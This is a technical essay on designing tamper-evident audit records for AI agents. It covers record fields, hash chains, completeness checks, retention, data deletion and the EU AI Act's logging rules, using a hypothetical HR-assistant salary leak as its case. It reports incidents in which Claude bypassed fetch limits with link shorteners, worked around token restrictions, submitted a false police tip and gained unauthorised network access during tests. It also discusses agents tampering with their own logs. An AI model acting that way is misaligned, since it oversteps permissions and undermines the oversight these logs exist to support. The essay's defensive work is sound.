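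Some methods are designed to infer what the software did not log. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. But Wang and colleagues conclude that such later analysis cannot faithfully recover the missing evidence.

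## What to record for each invocation

At 9:14 on April 2, the software that assembled Moreau's assistant had almost everything an investigator would later need, and saving it would have taken a few kilobytes. An invocation record is stored evidence of which configuration was in force and what the agent did under it.

### The fields

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Final text; template and its version; inserted values | What task and rules did the model receive, and who wrote them? |
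| Tools | Every definition sent to the model; version of the code behind each tool | What could the agent request, and what would each tool have done? |
| Guardrails | Version and settings; every decision, including "allowed" | Which checks ran, and with what result? |
| Knowledge sources | Index version, filter, query and passages fetched | What could the agent look up, and what did it read? |
| Model | Name requested; name the provider reported; settings | Which model produced the output? |
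| Credentials | Role or token identifier, scope and expiry; whose authority it carries | Which systems would accept the agent's calls, and on whose behalf? |
| Approvals | Approver, time, text the approver saw, number of uses | Did a person authorise this action? |
| Assembly rule | Version; inputs, with their source and date; parts left out | Why did the agent have this configuration? |

The final instructions show what the model received, and an auditor can use the template's version to find who approved the wording. If the final instructions differ from that version of the template by more than the inserted values, something changed the text before it reached the model.

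A tool's definition describes the tool to the model, but the code behind it determines what the tool does. A new release of that code could make a salary lookup return a whole team's pay without any change to the definition. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that stores, for each action, hashes of the agent's program, the code that wraps its tools and the skills it has loaded. The system also records the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, so an auditor can see whether a guardrail altered the arguments. If another company runs the tool's server, the agent's operator cannot hash the tool's code but can still record the server's address, the definitions the server sent and any version number it reported.

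The log needs to include every guardrail decision, even approvals, because otherwise an auditor can't distinguish an approval from a check that never ran. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that one person operated for 23 days. Its safety checks made 4,835 decisions, and a log of interventions alone would have omitted the 3,033 (63%) that let the input, tool call or output through unchanged.

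The record should also include the guardrail settings in force during the invocation. Springdrift's checks score each output and accept it without further analysis if the score is below 0.35. A separate monitor can tighten every threshold by multiplying it by 0.85, which lowers this one to about 0.30. An output with a score of 0.32 could therefore be accepted in the morning but need further analysis in the afternoon, even if the guardrail's version hasn't changed.

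Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for gateways and similar software on Kubernetes, specifies a span for the rule that decided each check. It separates the action (allow or deny) from the outcome of the check (success, failure or unknown), so an auditor can tell a refusal from a check that failed. If no rule allows a call, the trace attributes the denial to a built-in default rule. Spans for rules that did not affect the decision are optional, though an auditor would often want them, for example to learn that a rule about salaries existed but did not match the call.

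The credentials field should never contain the secret. AWS requires customers to create a role with the necessary permissions before they call an inline agent. An administrator can later change those permissions, so the record needs their version or a hash of them as well as the role's name. It should also show whether the tool calls carried the user's identity or only the application's.

An auditor needs to know what the approver saw, because agreeing to "Approve payment?" is different from agreeing to "Approve a payment of 9,000 euros to a new supplier?" Bindschaedler and colleagues store the text shown to the approver and recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also count how often the agent has used each approval. They cite research showing that an agent that retries a step or resumes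 after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. Without the count, two payments under one approval could both look authorised.

The record must include the value, source and date of each input to the assembly rule, because a value can be wrong, as Moreau's role was. When a model chooses the parts, as in AWS Labs' framework, the inputs are the user's request, the catalogue of parts, and that model's own prompt and settings. The record must also include the model's choice and the version of the catalogue, because the catalogue changes. For example, in AWS's post on the human-resources assistant, reposted by HKU SPACE, a new company policy leads to a new tool for booking business travel.

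It also helps to record what the rule left out. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes listing, for each run, which skills were installed, which were exposed to the agent, which were activated and which were excluded. A similar list for tools would show whether an employee's agent lacked the compensation tool because the rule withheld it or because nobody had built it yet.

Separate fields are easier to search than free text. In tests on synthetic data, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for particular guardrail decisions. Every result of a structured query was relevant, while about one in 77 results from a text search of ordinary logs was relevant (a precision of 0.013).

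### Why names are not enough

Many names in a configuration can later refer to something else. An endpoint called PROD may point to version 2 of an agent in April and version 5 in June. An investigator who finds "PROD" in an April record and looks it up in June will read the wrong instructions. To avoid this, the harness should resolve each name (find its current target) and store the target's version or hash.

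The same applies to a branch in a code repository, which resolves to a specific revision, and to a knowledge base, which resolves to a version of its index. Hagar points out that the model behind a name may also change. TRACE, the auditing framework he built for his election experiment, therefore stores both the model name it requested and the one the provider reported. The reported name is still only the provider's claim, but a difference between the two would alert an auditor to a substitution.

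The name originally requested is also worth recording, because it shows who chose the version. If a customer asked for PROD and got version 5, someone had pointed that endpoint at version 5, whereas a customer who asked for version 5 directly made the choice themselves. A version number works as the resolved value only if nobody can change that version's content and someone keeps it. For parts that callers can override, such as the instructions in AWS's newer harness, the record needs to include the text or its hash.

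### When to capture the configuration

The harness should capture the configuration immediately before sending the model its input, because anything captured earlier may still change. Springdrift, for example, fills a template with the agent's identity, recent performance and relevant past cases before each cycle. If the result exceeds a limit (8,000 characters by default), Springdrift shortens or removes the less important parts. A log of the original parts would then include text the model never received.

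Late capture also records additions that nobody intended. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness that by default searches the machine for instruction files, skills and extensions. Hagar turned this search off so that a researcher's own files could not affect an experiment, and TRACE still records whatever each session loads. TRACE's logger can run after Pi has formatted the request for the model's provider but before Pi sends it. For every model call, TRACE saves the complete context and the finished request, and the agent cannot access the logger.

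The harness should write the record rather than ask the model for it, because a model may misreport what it read, as Shah and Kathrotia note. The harness should also capture tool calls at a second point, after the guardrails have processed the arguments and just before the tool runs.

A company that uses a hosted agent service may not control the last step of assembling the prompt. With AWS's inline agents, AWS adds prompt templates that don't appear in the company's copy of the request, so an auditor also needs AWS's trace or log of model calls.

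Even the finished request can omit something that affects the model's output. Servers often keep some of a model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them at each step. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on open-weight models in which a server kept these calculations after the harness had discarded part of the conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, the stored calculations changed a decision that they should not have affected, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps state between turns, and they recommend recording the identifier of the stored calculations or noting that the provider does not reveal it.

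### Changes during a run

An agent's configuration can change between model calls, so for every call the harness should store hashes of the instructions and tool list it sent. For an agent that makes twelve calls, the tool-list hashes take 12 × 32 = 384 bytes. Logging only the changes would take less space, but a single missing entry would make every later tool list wrong.

The hashes show that something changed but not why, so the log should also record the cause of each change. If a tool appears halfway through a run, the entry should show whether the user selected it, a tool server announced it, or a rule added it when the agent entered a new phase.

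Skills enter the input in two stages, so the record needs to include the description at the start and, if the agent loads the skill, the full text and its revision at that step. According to *Memorix* (2026), harnesses insert rule files in full before the loop starts, while ordinary workspace files enter the input only when the agent reads them.

A summary that replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation can drop rules the user set. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which the summarising software kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was one such constraint. For each summary, Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording which constraints and identifiers it kept or dropped, together with a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it. Ordinary software can search the summary for an account number, but checking whether a paraphrased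 rule survived takes a model, so the record should also contain that model's prompt and answer.

Each sub-agent needs its own invocation record, linked to its parent's. Otherwise an auditor might find a payment without finding the request that led to it. The parent's record should contain the task, tools and authority the parent agent passed on and the result it got back. Springdrift arranges its log as a tree, with the user's or scheduler's request at the root and the sub-agents and tool calls below it. In Brady's 23 days of operation, the main agent delegated work 213 times.

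Memory can carry a change into later invocations. If an agent reads a malicious web page and saves part of it as a memory, the text may affect a conversation weeks later. TRACE logs how the harness selected each memory, turned it into text, inserted it and modified it. Shah and Kathrotia also record the source of every new memory. They say the operator has to keep the original conversation for as long as the memory exists, so that auditors can still look up the source.

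### How much space the records take

Suppose a company runs one million invocations a day, each with a configuration of 40 KB in five components of 8 KB. Saving a full copy every time takes

1,000,000 × 40 KB = 40 GB a day.

But most of these configurations consist of the same parts. If there are 5,000 distinct components, the company can store each one once and put five 32-byte hashes in each invocation record:

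5,000 × 8 KB = 40 MB for the components,

1,000,000 × 5 × 32 bytes = 160 MB for the hashes.

The total is 200 MB, or one two-hundredth of the space. The second day costs only 160 MB plus any new components.

This works only if the company hashes each part separately. A single hash of the whole configuration would change whenever any part changed, so the company would have to keep a complete copy of every combination. For the company with 20 parts and 98,304 possible configurations, storing the parts takes 160 KB at 8 KB each, while storing the combinations could take 3.9 GB at 40 KB each. Separate hashes also let an investigator find every invocation that used a faulty tool definition by searching for a single hash.

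The saving shrinks if the harness inserts the user's name and history into the instructions, because that component is then different for almost every invocation. One million versions of 8 KB each take 8 GB, which raises the daily total from 200 MB to about 8.2 GB. The company can avoid most of this increase by storing the template once and the inserted values separately. At 200 bytes per invocation, the values add 200 MB. A hash of the final text, which an auditor can use to check the reconstruction, adds another 32 MB.

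Retrieved text is harder to compress. If the index keeps its old versions, the operator only needs to log each passage's identifier and hash. But it cannot fetch yesterday's database result or web page again, so it has to store that text. At 5 KB per invocation, this adds 5 GB a day.

Records of the agent's actions can also take more space than its configuration. In Shah and Kathrotia's test software, a record of one event, such as a tool call or a summary, averaged 524 bytes without the full text. Ten of these per invocation would add 5.2 GB a day. Writing each record took little time, with a median of 81.6 microseconds for summaries and between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for the other seven types of event.

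### Hashes in place of content

A company concerned about privacy might keep only the hashes and discard the content. An auditor who has a suspected text can then hash it, and a match with the record shows that it is the same text. In *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of communication between agents, the researchers rebuilt their prompts from recovered templates and got the same hashes they had stored during the original runs. But they had not archived the exact source code for every run, so no single version of the code fully specifies all of their experiments.

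A hash of an agent's instructions cannot be used to recover them if nobody kept the text. If xAI had stored a hash of Grok's instructions for each reply, anyone with access to the hashes could have confirmed which replies used the published prompt. For the May 14 replies, they would have learned that the prompt was different but not what it contained.

A mismatch between two hashes does not show how much the underlying data differ. Adding one space or reordering the fields of a tool definition changes the whole hash. Software must therefore write the data in a single standard form before hashing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with fixed rules for field order and number encoding, because the common text format JSON allows both to vary.

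A hash may not hide short or predictable text. Suppose Moreau's record contained only a hash of the name she asked about. Anyone with the staff list could hash all 400 names and find the one that matched. An ordinary computer could also hash every whole-euro salary from 20,000 to 200,000, a total of 180,001 values, in less than a second. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can test guesses. If the company loses the key, its auditors can no longer use the hashes to confirm anything.

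Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a separate, restricted store for any text a reviewer may have to read. This division is sensible for most agents. Instructions and tool definitions rarely contain personal data, and an investigator usually needs to read them, so the company should keep them in full. Names, arguments and results can go in the restricted store, with keyed hashes in the record.

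### Existing designs

TRACE comes closest to a complete record of the model's input, since it saves the system prompt, every tool definition and the finished request. But Hagar built it for experiments in which the researcher chooses the configuration and no real user's rights are at stake. The data he lists include no guardrail decisions, approvals or credentials. A company could capture the input at the same point as TRACE but would also have to log this evidence about permission.

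The sample audit entry in Chen and colleagues' *Clawed and Dangerous* contains much of that evidence. It records a tool call that reads a project file, along with the user, the model, the permission token and its remaining lifetime, the policy version and the decision "allow". It omits the system prompt and the tools the agent did not call, so an auditor could establish that the policy allowed this call but not what else the agent could have done. The paper presents the entry as an illustration and warns against deploying it as it stands. The paper also recommends hashing parameters instead of logging them, yet the entry contains the file's path in plain text next to its hash.

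*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) takes a third approach and wraps the agent's own functions, so developers don't have to change its code. It makes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes. It also logs exchanges with the model, including any reasoning the model's provider returns, and traffic to databases and other outside systems. The raw prompts it captures may contain the instructions, but it has no field for the list of available tools or a guardrail's version. It stores arguments and results as summaries, so the entry for Moreau's lookup might omit Hartog's name.

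Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning can help explain why an agent acted, but an auditor doesn't need it to determine what the agent was permitted to do.

AgentTrace is also designed so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That is right for a debugging tool, but a company whose agent can read payroll data might prefer to refuse to start an invocation if it cannot save the configuration.

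Brady's Springdrift commits its configuration, memory and logs to a version-control system every five minutes by default. An operator can restore the agent to any committed state or list what changed between two of them. Between commits, Springdrift records each model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation in append-only logs. All of this took up 41.3 MB over the 23 days.

Committing the configuration every five minutes takes few resources and is useful for one long-lived agent whose configuration rarely changes. It would not suit agents that exist for a single request. At one million invocations a day, about 3,500 happen between two commits, and each may have a different configuration. If someone makes a change at 9:01 and reverses it at 9:04, the commits at 9:00 and 9:05 may also not record it.

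Shah and Kathrotia compared their own records with simpler logs in 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. Their full records detected 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 23.3% for OpenTelemetry-style spans and 16.7% for a log of tool calls. This comparison favors the full records because the researchers chose faults that correspond to the fields in their own design. Their tests with fields removed are more informative. Without the links that connect each piece of text to its source, they could identify the step that caused the fault in 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

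### A record for the human-resources case

With these fields, the record of Moreau's request might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Invocation | No. 7c41, April 2, 9:14:07; user I. Moreau |
| Assembly rule | Role rule, version 12. Input: role "manager", from the assistant's copy of the staff directory, last refreshed March 31, 23:30. Tools left out: none |
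| Instructions | Manager template, version 7 (hash 9f2c…); inserted value: user's name; final text (hash 41be…) |
| Tools | Holidays, expenses, data analysis, company policy, compensation (five hashes); compensation code, release 3.4 |
| Guardrails | Content filter, version 5, standard settings: allowed the question, allowed the reply. No check on tool arguments |
| Knowledge sources | Personnel index of April 1, manager filter; no passages fetched |
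| Model | Requested "large-latest"; provider reported "large-0315" |
| Credentials | Application's payroll role, permissions version 3: read access to all 400 pay records; user's identity not passed on |
| Approvals | None required, none given |
| Actions | 9:14:09, compensation lookup for one employee; name and result in the restricted store (keyed hashes a07d…, 5e13…) |
| Changes during the run | None; both model calls had the same instructions and tools |

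The record shows that Moreau's agent had five tools that morning, not the four the investigator found three weeks later, and that the application treated her as a manager. The date next to the role points to the cause, because the application's copy of the role is older than the change recorded in the directory's history. The investigator would next check the refresh job's log.

The record also shows the broad credential and the missing check on arguments, neither of which is related to the failed refresh. Even if the refresh had worked, Moreau could have made the same request on the afternoon of April 1, because the copy would not have been updated until that night.

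People other than Hartog may also have been affected. The investigator can search for every invocation on the morning of April 2 that used the March 31 copy and compare the role in each record with the directory. Anyone whose role had changed on April 1 had the wrong tools until the technician restarted the refresh at eleven. Some of them may have been new managers whose agents lacked the compensation tool.

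## Whether the record can be trusted and how long it lasts

The investigator can rely on the record of Moreau's request if nobody has altered it since April 2, if it leaves nothing out, and if it describes what ran. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. After Hartog's complaint, an administrator could change "manager" to "employee" in the stored record. The harness could have crashed before it wrote the entry for the salary lookup. Or the record could name version 7 of the manager template even though the model received an edited text. Cryptography works well against alteration but much less well against missing or false entries.

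### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues rank protection against alteration on four levels.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | People can change entries without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hash ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify entries without relying on the system that wrote them |

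Append-only storage accepts new entries and refuses requests to change or delete old ones. The refusal comes from the storage software, so an auditor has to trust whoever administers it. With a hash chain, the auditor can check the entries directly. Each hash covers the content of its own entry and the hash of the entry before:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃),

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries and H is the hash function. Suppose Moreau's log has three entries, and someone later changes the second from "compensation lookup" to "policy lookup". The hashes below are invented and shortened.

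| Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role from the copy: manager | 3a91 | 3a91 |
| 2. Compensation lookup, now "policy lookup" | c407 | 7b12 |
| 3. Reply sent | 58de | e06a |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 7b12, but the log contains c407, so the entry has changed. The forger could replace c407 with 7b12. The third hash then comes out as e06a and no longer matches the stored 58de. If the forger replaces that one too, the chain is consistent again and nobody can detect the change from the log alone. But the last hash is now e06a, and anyone who kept a copy of 58de will notice.

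A company therefore only has to protect the latest hash to protect everything before it. It could send that hash to an outside auditor every hour, after which nobody can rewrite older entries unnoticed. The logging software could also sign the hash with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. A forger without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for e06a.

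The outside copy is still needed when entries are signed. If someone deletes the last of three entries along with its signature, the shorter log still verifies, and the auditor has to know from another source that there were once three. Agent Flight Recorder, the logging system that also hashes an agent's tools, can publish its hashes on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia report that in tests on synthetic data it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as forks, in which a log has two different continuations.

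A log has to be protected against tampering from the start, because a company that signs its log after a complaint proves only that the log hasn't changed since it was signed. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### What a valid chain does not prove

If the harness never writes an event to the log, the hash chain shows no gap. Without the second entry, the harness would compute the hash of "reply sent" directly from the first entry, and the chain would still be valid. Numbering the entries does not help, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes.

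Whoever holds the signing key can write a false entry and sign it. The signature proves that someone used the key, not that the entry is true. Honest software can sign misleading entries too, as with Moreau's out-of-date role. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness for agents that run on a user's own machine. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent may send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model itself supplies the confidence value as an argument of the tool call. A signed entry could prove that the check received a value of 0.95, but not that this confidence was justified.

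### Who writes the record

An agent with a shell can edit any file its account can write to, including a log on the same machine, and can use any key its account can read. Even with no motive to hide anything, an agent told to free disk space might delete the logs.

Telling the agent not to tamper with the log is weak protection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and others in which it worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee. The log and its key should therefore be kept where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

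Shah and Kathrotia put the audit log and the active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. They also keep these records separate because harnesses sometimes roll back an agent to an earlier state after a failed attempt. A rollback removes the later part of the session history, so an audit log kept there would lose its evidence of the attempt.

The record is harder to protect from the operator. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator cannot rewrite the store. Jin and colleagues also trust the harness and the application around it. These assumptions are reasonable for finding faults, but Moreau's employer runs the assistant, keeps its records, and may have to answer to Hartog for what they contain. If a separate team ran the logging service and held its key, someone in one team would need help from the other to forge a record.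 An outside copy of the latest hash would protect against forgery if the two teams later colluded. Neither measure would help if an entry was false when the harness submitted it.

### Finding missing entries

Software can find some omissions by checking a log against rules that every complete log satisfies. In Agentao, every attempted tool call must have an event that records the decision to allow it, deny it or ask a person. If the harness executes the call, the log must also have a start event and an end event, in that order:

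decision ≺ start ≺ end,

where ≺ means "comes before". A denied call needs a decision and a cancelled outcome. Each call has a stable identifier, so a program can sort the events by call and check them.

| Call | Decision | Start | End | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allow | Present | Completed | Complete |
| B | Allow | Present | Missing | The software crashed, or an entry is missing |
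| C | Missing | Present | Completed | The call bypassed the check, or an entry is missing |
| D | Deny | None | Cancelled | Complete |
| E | Deny | Present | Completed | The refusal did not stop the call |

Jin and colleagues' pseudocode does not quite follow their own rules. It returns an error for an invalid call before recording any decision, and when a person refuses a call, it adds no outcome to the trace. They describe the stored event log as append-only, which corresponds to level 1, and they report no quantitative evaluation. The rules are still useful because any harness could adopt them.

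For an agent assembled at runtime, the rules should also cover the configuration. Every model call needs hashes of its instructions and tool list, and each hash must point to stored content. Any tool the model successfully called must appear in the list it received. Every sub-agent's record needs a parent. In Moreau's case, a program would check for two tool-list hashes, one for each model call, and look for the compensation tool in the first list.

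These checks are harder for events that do not always happen, such as retries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest the log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

If the harness loses an entire invocation, the remaining records can still satisfy every rule, so detecting the loss requires a log that the harness does not write. The payroll database, for example, can log its own reads. If it logged 1,204 reads under the assistant's role on April 2 and the invocation records contain 1,203, one read is unexplained. The comparison is easier if the harness sends the invocation's identifier with each call, because matching by time becomes unreliable when many people use the assistant at once. An action that appears only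 in the invocation records also needs an explanation, since the call may have failed before reaching the database or the entry may be false.

A recent incident shows how such a log can confirm an agent's action. Anthropic's October report lists a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) identifies the website as a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on July 18, it submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the site's own records, marked as spam.

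For almost twelve weeks, the police had an independent record of the action but no reason to look for it. It is easy to confirm a suspected event with such a log, but finding an unsuspected one requires routinely comparing the two logs.

### Whether the record describes what ran

An intact and complete record can still be wrong about the conditions in which an agent worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An exact copy of the instructions would repeat the false statement, so an auditor would need the test environment's network settings or evidence of traffic to discover the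 connection.

The link-shortening cases raise a similar problem for tool calls. A log that keeps only the arguments would contain the shortened link but not the address of the page Claude reached. The harness should record the final address as well.

An auditor can test the record by repeating the assembly if ordinary code assembled the agent, but not if a model chose its parts. In Moreau's case, running version 12 of the role rule on the role "manager" and the recorded copy of the directory should produce the five recorded tool hashes. Filling in version 7 of the template should produce instructions that match the recorded hash. A mismatch would mean the record is wrong or some other input affected the result.

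An attacker can also plant false information about where a text came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged, because the check relied on a statement inside the tool's output. The researchers fixed this by tying each result to the call that produced it, which the harness can do without reading the text.

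### The Aegis test

Aegis is a firewall that sits between the model's tool calls and the tools. It extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a hash-chained and signed record, which puts it at level 3.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, which included prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the agent reads), unauthorised tool use and data theft. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would not notice the delay, because a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

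The delay is the most convincing of these results. Shah and Kathrotia cite a median of about 0.048 milliseconds for hash-chained logging alone, so most of the delay probably comes from scanning the text and sending it to the firewall. A company cannot reasonably object that protected records would make its agents too slow.

The attack result is weaker evidence. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a firewall that missed 6% of attacks would block all 48 about one time in twenty, since 0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05. But the researchers chose the attacks, whereas a real attacker would look for ones the firewall misses. At ten million calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would also mean 120,000 wrongly flagged calls.

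These figures don't measure whether the log is complete. Aegis records the tool, arguments, output, time and decision of each call that passes through it, but it doesn't record calls that take another route. According to Nian and colleagues, it captures the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

### Recording how text moves through an agent

Shah and Kathrotia propose an architecture that records more than tool calls. They distinguish four stores that an agent reads from and writes to. The working context is the model's current input and the intermediate calculations the server keeps for it. The session history is the full transcript of a run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and web pages. The persistent memory lasts from one run to the next.

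The harness writes a record whenever something moves between these stores or is rewritten in one of them.

| Transfer | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool results and documents enter the input | They contain hidden instructions |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool definitions and memories enter the input | Security rules arrive as text that no check enforces |
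| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | The summary drops a user's constraint |
| Memory write | Text from a run enters the memory | The text is false or malicious |
| Consolidation | Software merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use |
| Action | A tool call changes the environment | The change is unauthorised |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Discarded text still affects the server's calculations |
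| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | Errors spread, or the sub-agent gets too much authority |

All eight transfers use one record format. A record starts with the type of transfer, the session, the step, the time and the hash of the previous record. It then identifies who or what acted, on whose responsibility and under which approval. It lists each piece of input and output text with a hash and labels for trustworthiness and sensitivity, followed by the checks that ran and their results. Records of actions and rollbacks also include identifiers for the saved state of the agent and the server.

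The input and output hashes allow another completeness check. Each piece of text that goes into a transfer should have come out of an earlier one or entered from a known source. If a memory appears in the model's input and no record explains how it got into the store, a record is missing or someone changed the memory directly.

The architecture covers much of an agent's configuration because its context assembly record contains hashes of the rule files, tool definitions and memories. But the format has no field for the facts that determined which of these were selected, such as Moreau's role and the date of its copy.

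Shah and Kathrotia tested a working Python version on the same 240 simulated runs in which full records detected 98.3% of the faulty ones. Checks that needed no model call detected 91.7%, missing only dropped constraints that the summary had paraphrased. Neither the full records nor these checks raised a false alarm on the 120 runs without faults, whereas OpenTelemetry-style spans did on 35% of them. The faults included forged sources and reused approvals, but no attacks on the log itself. The test therefore supports the choice of fields, while the case for the log's resistance to tampering rests on earlier work on hash chains. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs broader tests with real models in production systems.

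### How long incidents take to surface

A trustworthy record is useless if the company deletes it before anyone asks a question. OpenClaw's 24-hour limit on log files would have deleted the evidence long before Hartog complained. Real incidents can take much longer to discover. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) cites a police statement that Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and notified the police on October 7. By the time of the discovery, a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted, and one kept for 90 days would have had 18 days left.

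In its report, Anthropic could still say what Claude's instructions had been. According to ABC News, they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

One of the four security incidents, from January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic identified it in August, between six and eight months later. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed set while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

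Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept transcripts that nobody had considered suspicious. Two cases from one company cannot establish a typical delay, and they probably understate it, since an incident is much less likely to be discovered once its logs are gone. But they show that a retention limit of 30 or even 90 days can be too short.

Keeping the configuration for a long time takes little storage. For the company with one million invocations a day, the estimated 160 MB of configuration hashes a day adds up to about 58 GB a year. A year of action records takes about 1.9 TB, and a year of retrieved text about 1.8 TB. Retrieved text is also more likely to contain personal data, so it makes sense to keep it for less time than the configuration. The law may set minimum retention periods or require deletion.

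Whatever retention period a company chooses, it should keep each component until the last invocation record that refers to it expires. If it keeps records for two years but deletes a tool's definition when it releases the next version, the older records will contain hashes of a definition that auditors can no longer retrieve. The same rule applies to the public keys that auditors need to check old signatures.

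### Deleting personal data from a chained log

A hash chain makes deletion look like tampering. If the second entry of Moreau's log contained Hartog's name and salary, blanking them would change the entry's hash and break the chain. A company that may have to delete such data needs to plan for this before it writes the first entry.

It can keep the data outside the chain:

1. The harness creates a random key for the name and computes a keyed hash.
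2. It puts the keyed hash in the chained entry, and the name and its key in a restricted store.
3. To delete the name, the company erases both the name and the key from the restricted store.

The chained entry never changes, so the chain remains valid. Erasing the key matters because anyone who still had it could recover the name by guessing. Each item needs its own key, because if the company destroyed a key shared by the whole log to protect Hartog, it could no longer check everyone else's data.

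The alternative is to encrypt the name, put the encrypted text in the log and compute the chain from that text. The company keeps the encryption key elsewhere and destroys it when it has to delete the name. The chain is still valid because the encrypted text stays in the log, but nobody can read the name. This method is useful if there are copies of the log in backups or with auditors, because destroying one key makes the name unreadable in all of them. It fails if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key store, or if someone later breaks the encryption.

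Shah and Kathrotia note that keyed hashes cannot replace screenshots, because an auditor has to see what was on the screen. They suggest storing only the relevant part of the image or removing personal data before archiving. The harness has to crop or redact the image before computing its hash, or the stored image will not match the hash.

The company should also log each deletion, with the time, the reason and the person who ordered it. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell a routine deletion from the destruction of evidence. As soon as someone complains, the company should suspend deletion of the relevant records. If the restricted store had kept names for only two weeks, the investigator could still have proved that Moreau's assistant looked up a salary at 9:14:09, but not that the salary was Hartog's.

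## What laws and standards require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to log what certain AI systems do and to keep the logs for at least six months. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents count as AI systems under the Act, although neither the Act nor its draft standards use "agent" as a legal category. The Act's article on logs does not mention instructions or tools, so lawyers have to infer from more general wording whether a company must record an agent's configuration.

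### The duty to keep logs

The logging rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make its functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. They must cover events relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification" (roughly, a change that calls for a new assessment);
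- monitoring the system once it is on the market;
- monitoring by the organisation that uses it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what a system can record. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires of them. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces all three articles in its guide to record-keeping.

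A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Moreau's employer built its assistant and uses it, so it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer if the assistant were high-risk.

Articles 19 and 26 require a company to keep logs only to the extent that they are under its control. This limit matters for hosted agents because a company that never requests AWS's trace of an inline agent could argue that it has no such log to keep. A regulator could better counter that argument with Article 12, which requires the system to be capable of recording the log.

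The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs would have been ample for Hartog's complaint but perhaps too short for the January 2026 incident in Anthropic's security tests, so a company should not treat it as a recommendation.

### Which agents are high-risk

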